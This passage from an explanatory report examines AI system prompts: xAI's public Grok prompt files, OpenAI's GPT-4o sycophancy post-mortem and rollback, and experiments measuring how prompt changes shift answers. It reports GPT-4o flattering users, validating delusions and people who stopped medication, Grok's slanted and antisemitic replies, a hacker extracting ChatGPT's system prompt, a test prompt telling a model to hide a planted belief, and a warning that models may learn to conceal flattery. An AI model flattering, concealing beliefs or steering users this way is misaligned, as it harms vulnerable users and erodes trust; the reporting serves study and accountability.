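The main advantage of a public file over a screenshot is that it records changes. Readers could see that xAI had deleted a line from Grok 3's prompt while keeping it in a newer model's, and that it had added the sentence about independent analysis within a few days of the complaints. They could also run old and new versions of the prompt and compare the results, as The New York Times later did. These comparisons did not depend on getting a chatbot to reveal its prompt or on the company's account of events.

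A date on GitHub shows when text entered the file, but the text may have reached the product earlier, later or never. The log can also identify the account that uploaded an edit, but not who requested or approved it. xAI gave its reasoning in the comment of 13 July, when it wanted people to know that it disapproved of Grok's searches. It did not explain why it had wanted Grok to treat the media as biased, or why Grok 4 was still allowed to be politically incorrect after xAI had withdrawn that permission from Grok 3.

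xAI published the prompts voluntarily, so it could also stop updating them, a possibility DiResta had raised at the start. In May 2026 the files were still online but six months out of date.

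## Evidence from a technical post-mortem: the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

xAI's public files recorded when it changed a line of Grok's prompt but seldom why. In spring 2025, OpenAI did roughly the reverse. It kept ChatGPT's prompt private, but after an update to its GPT-4o model made the chatbot flatter its users, the company published a post-mortem, a written account of what had gone wrong and why. Researchers call the fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. OpenAI traced it mainly to training, where there was no sentence for outsiders to find.

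### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), the company gave no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify. The entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned memory, scientific problems and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made ChatGPT more proactive, but gave users no reason to expect flattery.

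Complaints began almost immediately. VentureBeat (2025) described a Reddit post in which ChatGPT called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Goldman (2025), a Fortune reporter, described a milder case in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. When Goldman asked for feedback on an outline, ChatGPT called the material "absolutely pivotal". Goldman enjoyed the praise at first, but then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever say that an idea was second-rate.

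Other replies could have done harm. When a user pretended to have paranoid delusions, GPT-4o praised the user's clarity and self-trust. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported that the chatbot reassured people who wrote that they had stopped taking their medication or had harmed animals. Some users were testing the chatbot's limits, but OpenAI itself wrote that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

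By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it edited ChatGPT's system prompt as a quick fix, and the next day it began rolling ChatGPT back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a much longer one on 2 May.

### The line about the user's vibe

Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced the prompt edit on X, writing that the company had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. McLaughlin had blamed the system message, so Willison asked in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* whether anyone had copies from before and after the edit. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted both.

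In the old text, OpenAI told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's "tone and preference" over the course of a conversation and to "match the user's vibe". In the new text, OpenAI told it to be both warm and honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

The old wording could encourage flattery. Suppose a man writes excitedly that he is about to leave his job and open a café that serves soggy cereal. Matching his tone calls for an excited reply. The model could reply warmly and still advise against the plan, as a friend might, but OpenAI also asked it to adapt to his preferences, and he would prefer to hear that the plan is good. Each approving reply then becomes part of the conversation the model continues. The new wording separates the tone of a reply from its judgment of the user's idea.

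OpenAI later confirmed that the line in the system prompt did not cause the flattery, although its wording fitted the behaviour, an employee had blamed the system message, and OpenAI had replaced the line. Willison added that, according to other observers, the phrase had been in the prompt long before the flattery became a problem. If they were right, the phrase alone could not explain the sudden change.

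xAI blamed a very similar line for Grok's antisemitic replies in July. Both companies could be right, because they had trained their models differently.

Outsiders could not settle the matter by testing the updated GPT-4o with both prompts. Neowin reported at the launch that the update was available only in ChatGPT and not to developers, who can supply their own instructions. OpenAI removed the update from ChatGPT within days.

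### How users' ratings could reward flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) first explains how the company updates a model. Staff test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into one new version. In post-training, the model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

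The score combines several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec and appeals to users. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret because a user may press it when an answer is right or when it is pleasant to read.

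Some invented numbers show how such a signal can change the result. A user submits a weak business plan, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering one. The main signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The signal from users' ratings scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 60% of the total and the ratings for 40%, the scores are:

- Candid answer: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64
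- Flattering answer: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

The training now favours flattery, even though the main signal still gives the candid answer a higher score and has more weight. If the ratings had counted for only 20%, the candid answer would have won by 0.72 to 0.58. A modest new signal can look harmless when tested separately, yet change which answer wins once other changes have weakened the main signal.

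OpenAI believed that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, had together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights or explain what the primary signal measured.

Later research supports the premise that people reward flattery. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises a study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford, published in *Science* in March 2026. In an experiment with 2,405 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot became more certain they were in the right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again. They would presumably press the thumbs-up button too, although the experiment did not test this.

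It is less clear whether using ratings in training was new. OpenAI's short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models, while its long post described the ratings as an additional signal introduced with this update. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the data this way for the first time after collecting it for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, read the account the same way and thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. The two posts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the ratings for something else, such as comparing finished models.

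Memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, may have played a smaller part. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly, and did not describe how. One plausible explanation is that if a user told ChatGPT about a revolutionary discovery last week, the claim is already in the model's context when they start a new conversation today. Of the factors OpenAI listed, memory is the closest to a prompt because it supplies the model with text.

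### Good results and uneasy testers

Before a release, OpenAI runs a new model through standard sets of questions and safety tests, and experienced staff talk to it in what they call a "vibe check". OpenAI then gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users who still have the old version.

The April update did well on the standard questions, and trial users seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' concerns justified holding back a model with good results. It released the model and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

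The trial and the training both relied on what users liked at the time. If ratings had pushed the model towards flattery, the flattery would look like an improvement in a trial that counted ratings. OpenAI overruled the testers, who were the main check that did not depend on users' approval.

Six months later, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) filled in some of what OpenAI had left out. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, they interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Staff called the winning version "HH". Four employees recalled that trial users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure for the product team. In its post, OpenAI had mentioned only "usage patterns".

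Their report also gives a different impression of the testers than OpenAI's account did. OpenAI had written that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to the report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the release.

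Both versions could be literally true if the Slack discussion did not count as part of the testing. But OpenAI's version suggests a vague unease that managers might reasonably have discounted, while the employees say people had identified and named the fault. If the employees are right, the company released a model despite a specific warning, which is a more serious failure than lacking a test.

A test was also feasible. Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out.

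### A published rule and a model that broke it

OpenAI acknowledged in the long post that its Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy and that its tests had not been broad or deep enough to catch it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Goldman that the spec had "an entire section" on the subject. He found it concerning that OpenAI had trained and released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it intended.

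Someone who read the Model Spec that weekend to learn how ChatGPT behaved would therefore have been misled. But because OpenAI had published its rule against flattery, critics could hold the company to it, and OpenAI could hardly defend the flattery as a choice of personality.

Adler also warned that training a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, wrote in a post that VentureBeat quoted that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was so bad at being a sycophant, and that later systems would be harder to catch. Users noticed the April update because it praised absurd ideas. They might never have noticed a model that slightly overrated every business plan, and such a model could still have had good trial results.

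### A prompt edit for a training fault

If OpenAI's account is right, no hidden instruction caused the flattery. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin suggested that once training has made a model sycophantic, a company cannot simply switch the behaviour off with a prompt. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, told Reddit users after the rollback that prompts are too blunt a tool for teaching something as subtle as how to disagree gracefully.

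OpenAI nevertheless thought that Sunday's prompt edit would mitigate "much of the negative impact quickly". Such an edit can help even if the prompt didn't cause the problem, because an instruction not to flatter may restrain a model regardless of why it flatters.

The old line may still have contributed. A model newly trained to please might respond more strongly to an instruction to adapt to the user's preferences than its predecessor did. OpenAI denied that the phrase was the cause but did not publish a comparison that would rule out a smaller effect. On the available evidence, this was mainly a training failure, and the prompt change was a temporary fix.

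The initial fix was itself a hidden instruction. It took effect on Sunday night and changed how ChatGPT was told to talk to its users, who then numbered about 500 million a week. McLaughlin announced the fix, but the public learned its wording only because Pliny had extracted it. Willison wished that OpenAI would publish its prompts so that such tricks were unnecessary.

### Whether the fix worked

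Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to a version from late March, known inside the company as "GG". GG was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because that would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

A newsletter article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, names a version from November 2024 instead. The March date is more likely because it comes from interviews with OpenAI's staff and fits the release notes. OpenAI wrote there that it had reverted "the most recent update", and the update before that dated from 27 March. If the March date is right, the "more balanced" version that OpenAI described on 2 May was balanced mainly by comparison with HH.

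Early outside checks were informal. After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, and it replied that no evidence supports the idea that any human is literally a deity (CNN, 2025). This was better than some replies users had posted, but a single extreme question reveals little about ordinary flattery. Others began building repeatable benchmarks. Thacker and a friend made one in response to the incident, described in *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025), and developer Tim Duffy released another, syco-bench.

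Adler, who had once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, posted *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* on 8 May under the name sjadler (2025). Adler argued that OpenAI should certainly have had tests for sycophancy, but that it also mattered what those tests would have shown. For instance, a model could pass a test made up of absurd business plans and still flatter people about plausible ones.

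Adler later examined a conversation from after the rollback. Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent 21 days in May talking to ChatGPT. Its reassurances led him to believe he had discovered mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet. The restored version could evidently still sustain a delusion for weeks, though one case doesn't show how often it did.

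Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. Not all of these cases can be traced to HH, because it was in use for only a few days and some of the troubling conversations the reporters describe began in March.

A larger improvement came with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* gives OpenAI's figures. In targeted tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

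Complaints have continued into the era of GPT-6, although the results of five tests in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* were better than the complaints suggested. Other companies' models have also had the problem. The Stanford researchers compared 11 models from several companies with people who had answered the same requests for advice. Lee reports that people approved of the user's behaviour 39% of the time, and that the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) described research from Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which repeated pushback got chatbots to accept that the Earth is flat. The University of Cincinnati said that companies had made substantial changes since that study.

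### What the longer account made possible

Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin". The post briefly attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback", then listed planned improvements. Willison compared OpenAI's second post to a good post-mortem of a technical outage.

The extra detail let Lowe object to a particular reward signal and Adler point out that OpenAI had now plainly stated that it had no sycophancy test. It also let reporters compare the company's version of the testers' concerns with what employees remembered. xAI's much shorter account of the "white genocide" replies, two weeks later, gave outsiders little to examine beyond the fact that someone had changed a prompt.

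OpenAI's admission that it overruled its own testers is credible because the company had little to gain from making this up. But the employees' accounts suggest that OpenAI left out more awkward facts, including the daily return rate and the faults of the version it restored.

Readers still have to take OpenAI's central explanation on trust. Only the company has the reward weights, the trial results and the testers' notes, and nobody outside it can retrain GPT-4o with the thumbs-up signal removed to see whether the flattery disappears. OpenAI also did not name the people who approved the release.

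A technical explanation may also be correct but incomplete. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) argued that the episode was far more than a problem of training methods. OpenAI's post-mortem explains how users' approval came to count for too much, but says little about why a company might want it to count. The pressure to please users continued after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and complained that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

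### Promises about announcing updates

OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that it had not announced the April update properly. It promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's release notes have become more informative since then. In August 2024, the company had described an update as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. On 22 January 2026, it disclosed a change to the system prompt meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, though the entry did not include the new text. In March 2026, it reported that an update reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a further note from 23 November 2026.

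The notes also record lapses. In June 2025, weeks after the promise, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The notes have no entry for that version's release. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spends thinking at two settings and, by mistake, at the "Extended" setting as well. It disclosed this on 4 February, when it corrected the mistake, so people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it for 25 days with no explanation in the notes.

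OpenAI has kept its promise about limitations less well. It listed known faults with its June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice feature, but the entries for changes to the models' style in 2026 mostly describe improvements.

OpenAI has followed up on its promise of better tests with more than the sycophancy figures for GPT-5. It also published baseline results on emotional reliance and mental health with its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of what it wanted.

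OpenAI's most important commitment was to block a release when testers' judgment or other indirect evidence pointed to a problem with the model's behaviour, even if the trial results looked good. Outsiders cannot check this from the release notes, because a model that OpenAI held back would not appear in them.

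## Experiments on what a change of prompt does

After most of these incidents, somebody blamed a particular line of the prompt. With GPT-4o, the obvious line was the wrong one. A fairly simple way to test such a claim is to ask the same model the same questions with and without the line and compare the answers. Outsiders can do this if they have the text and can reach the model through its API, the programming interface that lets developers send a model their own instructions.

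### Telling a real shift from chance

The tester keeps the model, its settings and the questions fixed and changes only the system prompt. Asking each question once under each prompt proves little, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and can answer differently even under the same prompt.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A tester suspects that the instruction "Assume that the media are biased" changes what a chatbot tells voters. She asks it whether newspapers generally report elections fairly, 100 times without the instruction and 100 times with it. The chatbot answers yes 60 times without the instruction and 40 times with it.

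To test whether chance could produce that gap, she shuffles all 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and counts the yeses in each. She repeats this thousands of times. If the instruction had no effect, her original groups should look like any other random split. But a gap of 20 points or more, in either direction, appears in only about 7 splits out of 1,000, so the instruction very probably made a difference.

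If she had collected only ten answers under each prompt and found 6 yeses under one and 4 under the other, the gap would again be 20 points. Dealing those answers at random into two groups of ten produces a gap at least that large about two times in three, so the result would be almost no evidence that the prompt made a difference. Statisticians call this procedure a permutation test.

A tester who asks many questions needs a stricter standard for each one. With 41 questions and a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm on each, the answers to about two would seem to shift even if the prompt had no effect.

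Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, used a permutation test to build an alarm for political or religious steering. They asked a model five general questions several times under one prompt and again under another. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the test compared the averages. In one set of trials, the second prompt made the model believe a conspiracy theory but told it not to mention the belief. The questions didn't mention the theory either, but the alarm was still right in 98 to 100 of 100 trials on each of three models. Some trials used the same prompt twice to check for false alarms, and there was at most one per model.

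Kröger and Barkett also wrote a version of xAI's published Grok 4 prompt that was slanted towards a conservative Christian worldview. The alarm got all 50 comparisons right, but all of them used that one rewritten prompt. The researchers could not test the unpublished prompt behind the "white genocide" replies.

Even a typing error in a prompt can set off the alarm. It detects that the answers have changed, but somebody still has to read them to find out whether the change matters and in which direction it goes.

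### The New York Times's test of Grok

For a 2025 article on how Musk was remaking Grok, The New York Times tested how the chatbot's answers changed under different system prompts. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through the API under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* notes that they asked the questions repeatedly. For comparison, they also tested "Unprompted Grok", a business product that runs without xAI's editorial instructions.

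FlowingData, a data visualisation site, quotes the main result. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about the government or the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Of the 41 answers, then, at least 21 moved right and about 14 moved left, so few stayed the same.

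One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok would not answer "without neutral statistics". In June, after Grok told an X user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, Musk complained that it was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. When the Times applied the prompt of 6 July, which allowed politically incorrect claims, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

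According to heise, an update just after the "MechaHitler" posts shifted Grok's answers significantly to the left, but the shift was undone within days. On 8 July, Grok answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". By 11 July, when its prompt included a warning against blindly trusting the mainstream media, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two.

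Without its system prompt, Grok gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concluded that the slant of the public version came from deliberate editorial choices. If the business product used the same trained model, the comparison supports the claim that the prompt caused the slant. It is harder to judge from the answers whether the slant was intended. Musk's public promises to fix particular replies are good evidence that he wanted those replies changed, but he presumably did not want a third of the answers to move left.

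The Times took the leftward shift as a sign of the limits on Musk's control. The shift may have occurred because an instruction to be independent and unafraid of giving offence makes a model state more firmly whatever views its training already favours, which could be conservative on regulation and liberal on abortion. Testing that explanation would require adding and removing one line at a time. The Times compared whole prompts that differed in several lines, so its results show the combined effect of those differences and cannot isolate the effect of the sentence about political incorrectness.

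### The greatest threat to Western civilisation

The most quoted example of Grok's changing answers is weaker evidence than the 41 questions. Latin Times (2025) reported that on 10 July 2025 an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation and explain how to mitigate it. Grok named misinformation, citing the World Economic Forum's annual report on global risks among its sources. Musk apologised for the reply. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that he promised to "fix that by morning", and that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a frequent concern of his.

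The sequence strongly suggests that somebody at xAI intervened. But much else changed between the answers on X before and after the promise. According to The Daily Beast, users were asking this question to try out Grok 4, which xAI had launched the night before. The two answers may therefore have come from different models. A search could also have returned different pages on the second day, including posts about Musk's complaint. To show that the prompt caused the change, a tester would have to ask Grok 4 the question many times under each of the prompts of 10 and 11 July, with the same search results each time.

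### When the model under test is not the one people used

The Times asked the same questions with each prompt, but it could only partly recreate the past. If reporters ran every prompt on one model, they isolated the effect of the prompts, but they may have tested the May prompt on a model that users didn't have in May. If they used a different model for each date, the results mix the effects of prompts and training.

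The version of Grok on X also receives text that isn't in the published prompt. A tester using only the published prompt would miss the posts in a thread and the unpublished instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies.

A model's answers through an API can differ greatly from its answers in a public product. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement stretched accepted ideas about evolution into a claim that migration erodes an ethnic group's genes. All the models correctly rated two control statements, one sound and one long refuted. On the migration statement, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through the API in February 2026. On the web, under the same model name, it answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs, and 40 and 42 in the other two.

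Scarso and colleagues regard the zeros as a breakdown, because Grok gave no reasons for them and once answered 40 and then 0 in the same reply. Whatever the cause, a tester who used only the API would have missed the zeros. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 also responded differently on the web and through the API. In November 2025, it refused to rate the statement in all 15 web runs but rated it 25 every time through the API.

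The same study recorded what looks like an unannounced change to Grok 4. In late October and early November 2025, the web version gave scores from 10 to 92, averaging 33. By 8–11 November, it was giving 70 to 75, while scores through the API had not changed. On 7 November, Musk had reposted a claim, attributed to sources inside xAI, that the company had updated Grok's system prompts. A prompt edit could explain the shift, since it could change the website's answers without affecting the API, but so could a change to the web version's settings or underlying model. xAI published no explanation.

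Even an API may not supply the same model every day. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers questioned Claude models daily and also asked each for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training material ends. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. On those six days its comments were also longer, averaging 82.5 against 71.0 on the other days, and its scores for proposed reforms were lower. A permutation test over every choice of 6 days out of 29 made chance a very unlikely explanation. Someone who tried one prompt on 17 September and another on 18 September could have mistaken this change for an effect of the prompt. Alternating the prompts in random order over the same hours avoids this problem.

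Older comparisons across months make it even harder to isolate the effect of a prompt. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. They traced part of the drop to the model's weaker response to requests to reason step by step, but they were comparing two versions of the model, not two prompts.

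Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. In 50 scripted conversations for each type of user, the user revealed a political identity and then asked about abortion. On a scale from 0 (most opposed to legal abortion) to 10, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones once it took a position. Grok 4.3 stopped adapting to liberals, who got answers between 3.9 and 4.7, but still gave strong conservatives an average of 0.83. With refusals counted as 5, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72 overall, so comparing only these averages would have shown very little change. Timoneda notes that the data show that behaviour changed, "not why".

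The format of survey questions may itself influence the model. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models all answered more like Democrats than Republicans under the standard prompts of earlier audits. But those prompts also suggested what kind of person was asking and which answer that person wanted. The Times used the same questions on each date, so this problem affects its comparison less than it would affect a single score. The comparison still doesn't show how far the shifts would appear in an ordinary argument on X.

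### Moving a fact about the user

Academic researchers have more control than reporters trying to reconstruct a product's past. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters where in a model's input the user is described. The study covered six commercial models and 50 descriptions of people, such as "Christian", "socialist" or "union leader". In one condition, the description was in the system prompt. In another, it was in the user's own message, for example "I am a Christian."

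Each model then described all 50 groups to each of the 50 audiences, for 2,500 descriptions per condition. A program scored how negative each description was. For each group, the researchers calculated the spread by subtracting the score with the friendliest audience from the score with the most hostile one, then averaged the spreads over the groups. If a model's description of centrists scored 0.7 with the most hostile audience and 0.1 with the friendliest, the spread for centrists would be 0.6. The table gives the average spread with the identity in the system prompt minus the average spread with it in the user's message.

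| Model | Difference in spread |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.003 |

The larger model from each company showed the larger difference. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists often "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When the user gave that information in a message instead, Claude described centrists as people who take ideas from both sides.

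In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as who should receive an organ transplant. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Only one of the six pairs is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. In all of the six models except Claude 3.5 Haiku, naming the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given with no identity than naming it in the user's message did.

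These results show clearly that a line users cannot see can affect the answers they get. They are less conclusive about whether the line's position matters, because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity" and the user's message did not. Some of the effect may come from this extra instruction. A cleaner test would use identical words in the system prompt and the user's message.

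The researchers also set temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, expecting this to make the answers repeatable. But answers can still vary at that setting. Scarso and colleagues used it when they asked one version of Grok the same question 20 times, and they got scores between 25 and 70.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) measured the effect of giving a model a political persona. The system prompt assigned the persona, and the user expressed an identity and an opinion. The persona accounted for 24.9% of the variation in the political stance of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, and about 21% for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the user's identity mattered more. Across the models, 58–66% of the variation came from differences between the individual questions. The persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user could then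 push the model. An operator could therefore noticeably shift a chatbot's starting position without making it much easier or harder to sway.

### What 287 papers claim about prompts

These studies found real but uneven effects, and the wider literature is similar. *Prompt Governance?*, a 2026 review by Neumann and colleagues, draws on a Scopus search for work from 2022 to 2025 on system-level instructions. They started with 923 records, screened 746 abstracts, read 373 papers in full and kept 287 that made a distinct claim about what such instructions achieve.

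They sorted the claims into eight kinds of goal. Six concern the AI system:

- alignment with the values of the people responsible for it or using it
- accessibility, meaning that people can control it in plain language
- adaptability to new roles and subjects
- performance on tasks
- stability of behaviour
- security against attack

The other two concern the prompt itself: how to write and maintain it, and how to make it open to audit.

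The review found conflicting results for every goal. Some papers report that stating values explicitly makes unsafe answers rarer, while others find that models follow values their developers trained in, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values a user supplies. Some papers report that a well-designed prompt improves accuracy, and others find no measurable effect. Giving a model a role is one of the most common uses of a system prompt, yet one paper concludes that the effect of roles on accuracy "might largely be random". Several studies found that ranking instructions helps keep behaviour consistent, but others found that models obeyed the lower-ranked instruction more reliably than the higher-ranked one. Long conversations and conflicting rules make behaviour less consistent.

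The review collected claims without combining effect sizes, so it does not show how often prompts work. Many of the contradictions may arise because the papers tested different models on different tasks. That would still make it hard to predict behaviour from the prompt text alone, since a result for one model may not hold for another. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control", which matters for policies that rely on disclosing prompts.

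This finding is consistent with the near-perfect score of Kröger and Barkett's alarm, because a new prompt can almost always change the answers in some way without reliably producing the answers its author wanted. The Times found both in Grok, where most answers shifted but many shifted in a direction Musk didn't want.

### A million posts without the prompts

A record of Grok's posts would be a convenient substitute for laboratory tests. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest public one, with 182,707 threads and 1,098,394 posts by users and Grok from March to early October 2025. This period includes both the "white genocide" replies and the "MechaHitler" posts.

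In the collection, people often asked Grok to settle political disputes, for instance over Nigerian presidential candidates or the war in Ukraine. Grok's posts drew about 37.5% fewer replies than human posts in the same threads. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's posts (0.09%) as toxic. Annotators who read them found that users had typically asked Grok to play a character or had written to it in a hostile tone that it copied.

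That last pattern resembles what xAI said happened in July, when old instructions told Grok to match the tone of a post. But the collection does not record which prompt Grok was using, so it cannot show whether an instruction caused the copying. The classifier found no identity attacks, although Grok had praised Hitler during the period. Migliarini and colleagues note that X may have removed the worst posts before collection, and they treat their figure as a lower bound. They also halved their sampling rate in July while adjusting their software. A researcher could still use the dates to look for sudden changes in Grok's behaviour, then test the prompts used before and after each change.

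### When a prompt is the cause

A prompt caused an incident if, with everything else the same, the behaviour would have disappeared or become much rarer without it. To show this, a tester needs the model version involved and all the text it received, including posts, search results and instructions added by other software. The suspect line must have been in use at the time. The tester then removes that line alone and repeats the questions often enough to rule out chance.

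The result may differ from one version of a model to the next. Suppose a company updates a model and users complain of flattery. These invented figures give the share of flattering answers in four tests:

| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 12% |
| Updated model | 40% | 60% |

The update is the main cause here, since it adds 30 points even without the line. The line makes things worse, but someone who tested it only on the old model would see a 2-point difference and wrongly conclude that it was harmless. OpenAI could have published a table like this for the "vibe" line in ChatGPT's prompt. xAI could publish one for Grok, which would test Ian Bicking's suspicion that Grok's training was to blame.

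Of the incidents, xAI's account of the antisemitic replies comes closest to this standard, though xAI has not published its tests. Outsiders have the prompt wording for Grok's source filter and WhatsApp's bot but no such test, and for Gemini they have neither.

Even without an experiment, we can say that a prompt very probably caused the "white genocide" replies, because their timing fits the edit that xAI reported. xAI could still publish the prompt line, but outsiders may be unable to test it on the model used at the time, because Timoneda found that Grok 3 is no longer available to query.

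## What laws and official inquiries can bring to light

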